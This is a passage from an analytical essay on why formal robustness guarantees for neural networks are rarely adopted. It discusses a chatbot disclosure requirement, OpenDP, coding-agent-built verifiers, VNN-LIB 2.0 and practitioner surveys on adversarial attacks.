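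For chatbots, a rule and a small network are available, but a precise specification is not. European Union law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Marco Casadio and three colleagues turned this requirement and a similar task about medical questions into the sentence-classification problems in the table. A small network has to recognize a question however the user phrases it. To express this requirement mathematically, they generated paraphrases of each question, converted them to lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them.

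A verifier can often prove within 20 seconds that the network classifies everything in such a box correctly. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The guarantee is weak because the box imperfectly translates "any way of asking" into numbers. Indifference and computing time don't explain the weakness, since the law sets a clear duty and the network is tiny. The aircraft example doesn't have this translation problem because "straight ahead and approaching" is already a range of angles and speeds.

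Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, is a guarantee that spread without relying on known physics. Cullen and colleagues present OpenDP, a differential privacy software project, as a model for certification. OpenDP's developers check both code and proofs, and the project quickly won support from researchers and programmers. The definition of privacy loss is the same for a hospital and a shop, so one software library can serve both. Robustness has no universal definition, because the changes that are harmless to a road sign differ from those that are harmless to a sentence.

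### Have coding agents raised adoption?

If engineering labour were the main barrier to using guarantees, they should already be coming into wider use, because AI coding agents now do much of the work that used to require specialists. These agents have made verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built with Claude Code, scored 2,278.6 points in the 2026 competition, against 2,344.0 for the winner. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. The gap between the two scores somewhat overstates Vibecheck's advantage, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor and attempted about half as many problem sets.

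Agents can also run verifiers for people who don't know how to use them. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes instructions that let agents such as Claude Code choose a property, run any of more than 60 software verifiers and interpret the results, with no manual setup. Those verifiers check ordinary programs, but someone could write similar instructions for neural network verifiers.

Both developments make guarantees easier to supply, but neither shows that more companies want them. Coding agents have also made software without guarantees much cheaper to produce. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* reports that a quarter of the start-ups in Y Combinator's winter 2025 group had programs that were 95% AI-generated, and describes code produced this way as unsuitable for safety-critical use because it comes with no evidence of correctness. The amount of verified software could therefore grow quickly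 while its share of all software falls. A test of the labour explanation would have to follow projects that need a proof and compare how often those with and without agents complete it.

The labour involved is an obstacle for some people who want proofs. Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, says that deploying verification has been harder than expected because engineers must connect verifiers with many other tools. One cause, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is that methods for training a network to have a property developed separately from methods for verifying it, and only the verifiers have a formal language for stating the property. An engineer may therefore have to express the same requirement twice. Daggitt's tool, Vehicle, uses one specification for both training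 and verification.

Until this year, VNN-LIB, the language verifiers use, could not express some useful requirements. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network never gives a less urgent warning when another aircraft comes closer, which requires comparing two runs of the same network. Version 2.0 can express such comparisons, and the 2026 competition included 50 problems of this type for the aircraft networks. A coding agent can translate such a rule into VNN-LIB, but for the road-sign camera, somebody first has to decide what the rule should be.

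### What the other explanations predict

Computing time should not be the main barrier to verification for the many companies with small models. Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that industrial datasets often have fewer features than the ones security researchers study, and verifiers handle networks with few inputs best. Yet these companies don't seem to be verifying their models. None of the surveys asked specifically about formal verification, but in 2020 only three of 25 organizations said they secured their models in any way. Computing time is a better explanation for why people who work with large image or language models don't verify them.

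If practitioners reject guaranteed methods because they perform poorly, we would expect complaints about accuracy. Kakkad and colleagues heard that concern, though from only 12 people. Poor performance does not explain why practitioners neglect protections that leave accuracy unchanged. The 2020 interviews suggest that many never compared methods because they had not looked into the attacks.

The explanation that guarantees miss what users need fits the evidence better. It predicts that many practitioners will dismiss the attack, as respondents did in nearly half of the written replies about changed inputs in the 2022 survey. It also predicts that practitioners will use proofs where the requirement is already a mathematical rule, as in aircraft and power grids. But these fields also tend to have small networks and strict regulators, so they cannot show which of the three factors matters most.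 The chatbot example helps a little to separate them, because it has a small network and a legal duty but still lacks a satisfactory guarantee.

Practitioners could also be wrong about what they need. In the 2022 survey, people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. Kakkad and colleagues found that people with cybersecurity education were also more concerned, while a background in machine learning alone made no significant difference. Worried people may seek out the knowledge, so these findings don't prove that learning about attacks causes concern. In the 2023 survey, knowledge of AI security had no effect on how much access outsiders had. Teaching engineers about AI security might therefore lead more of them to want protection, including some whose models no outsider can reach.
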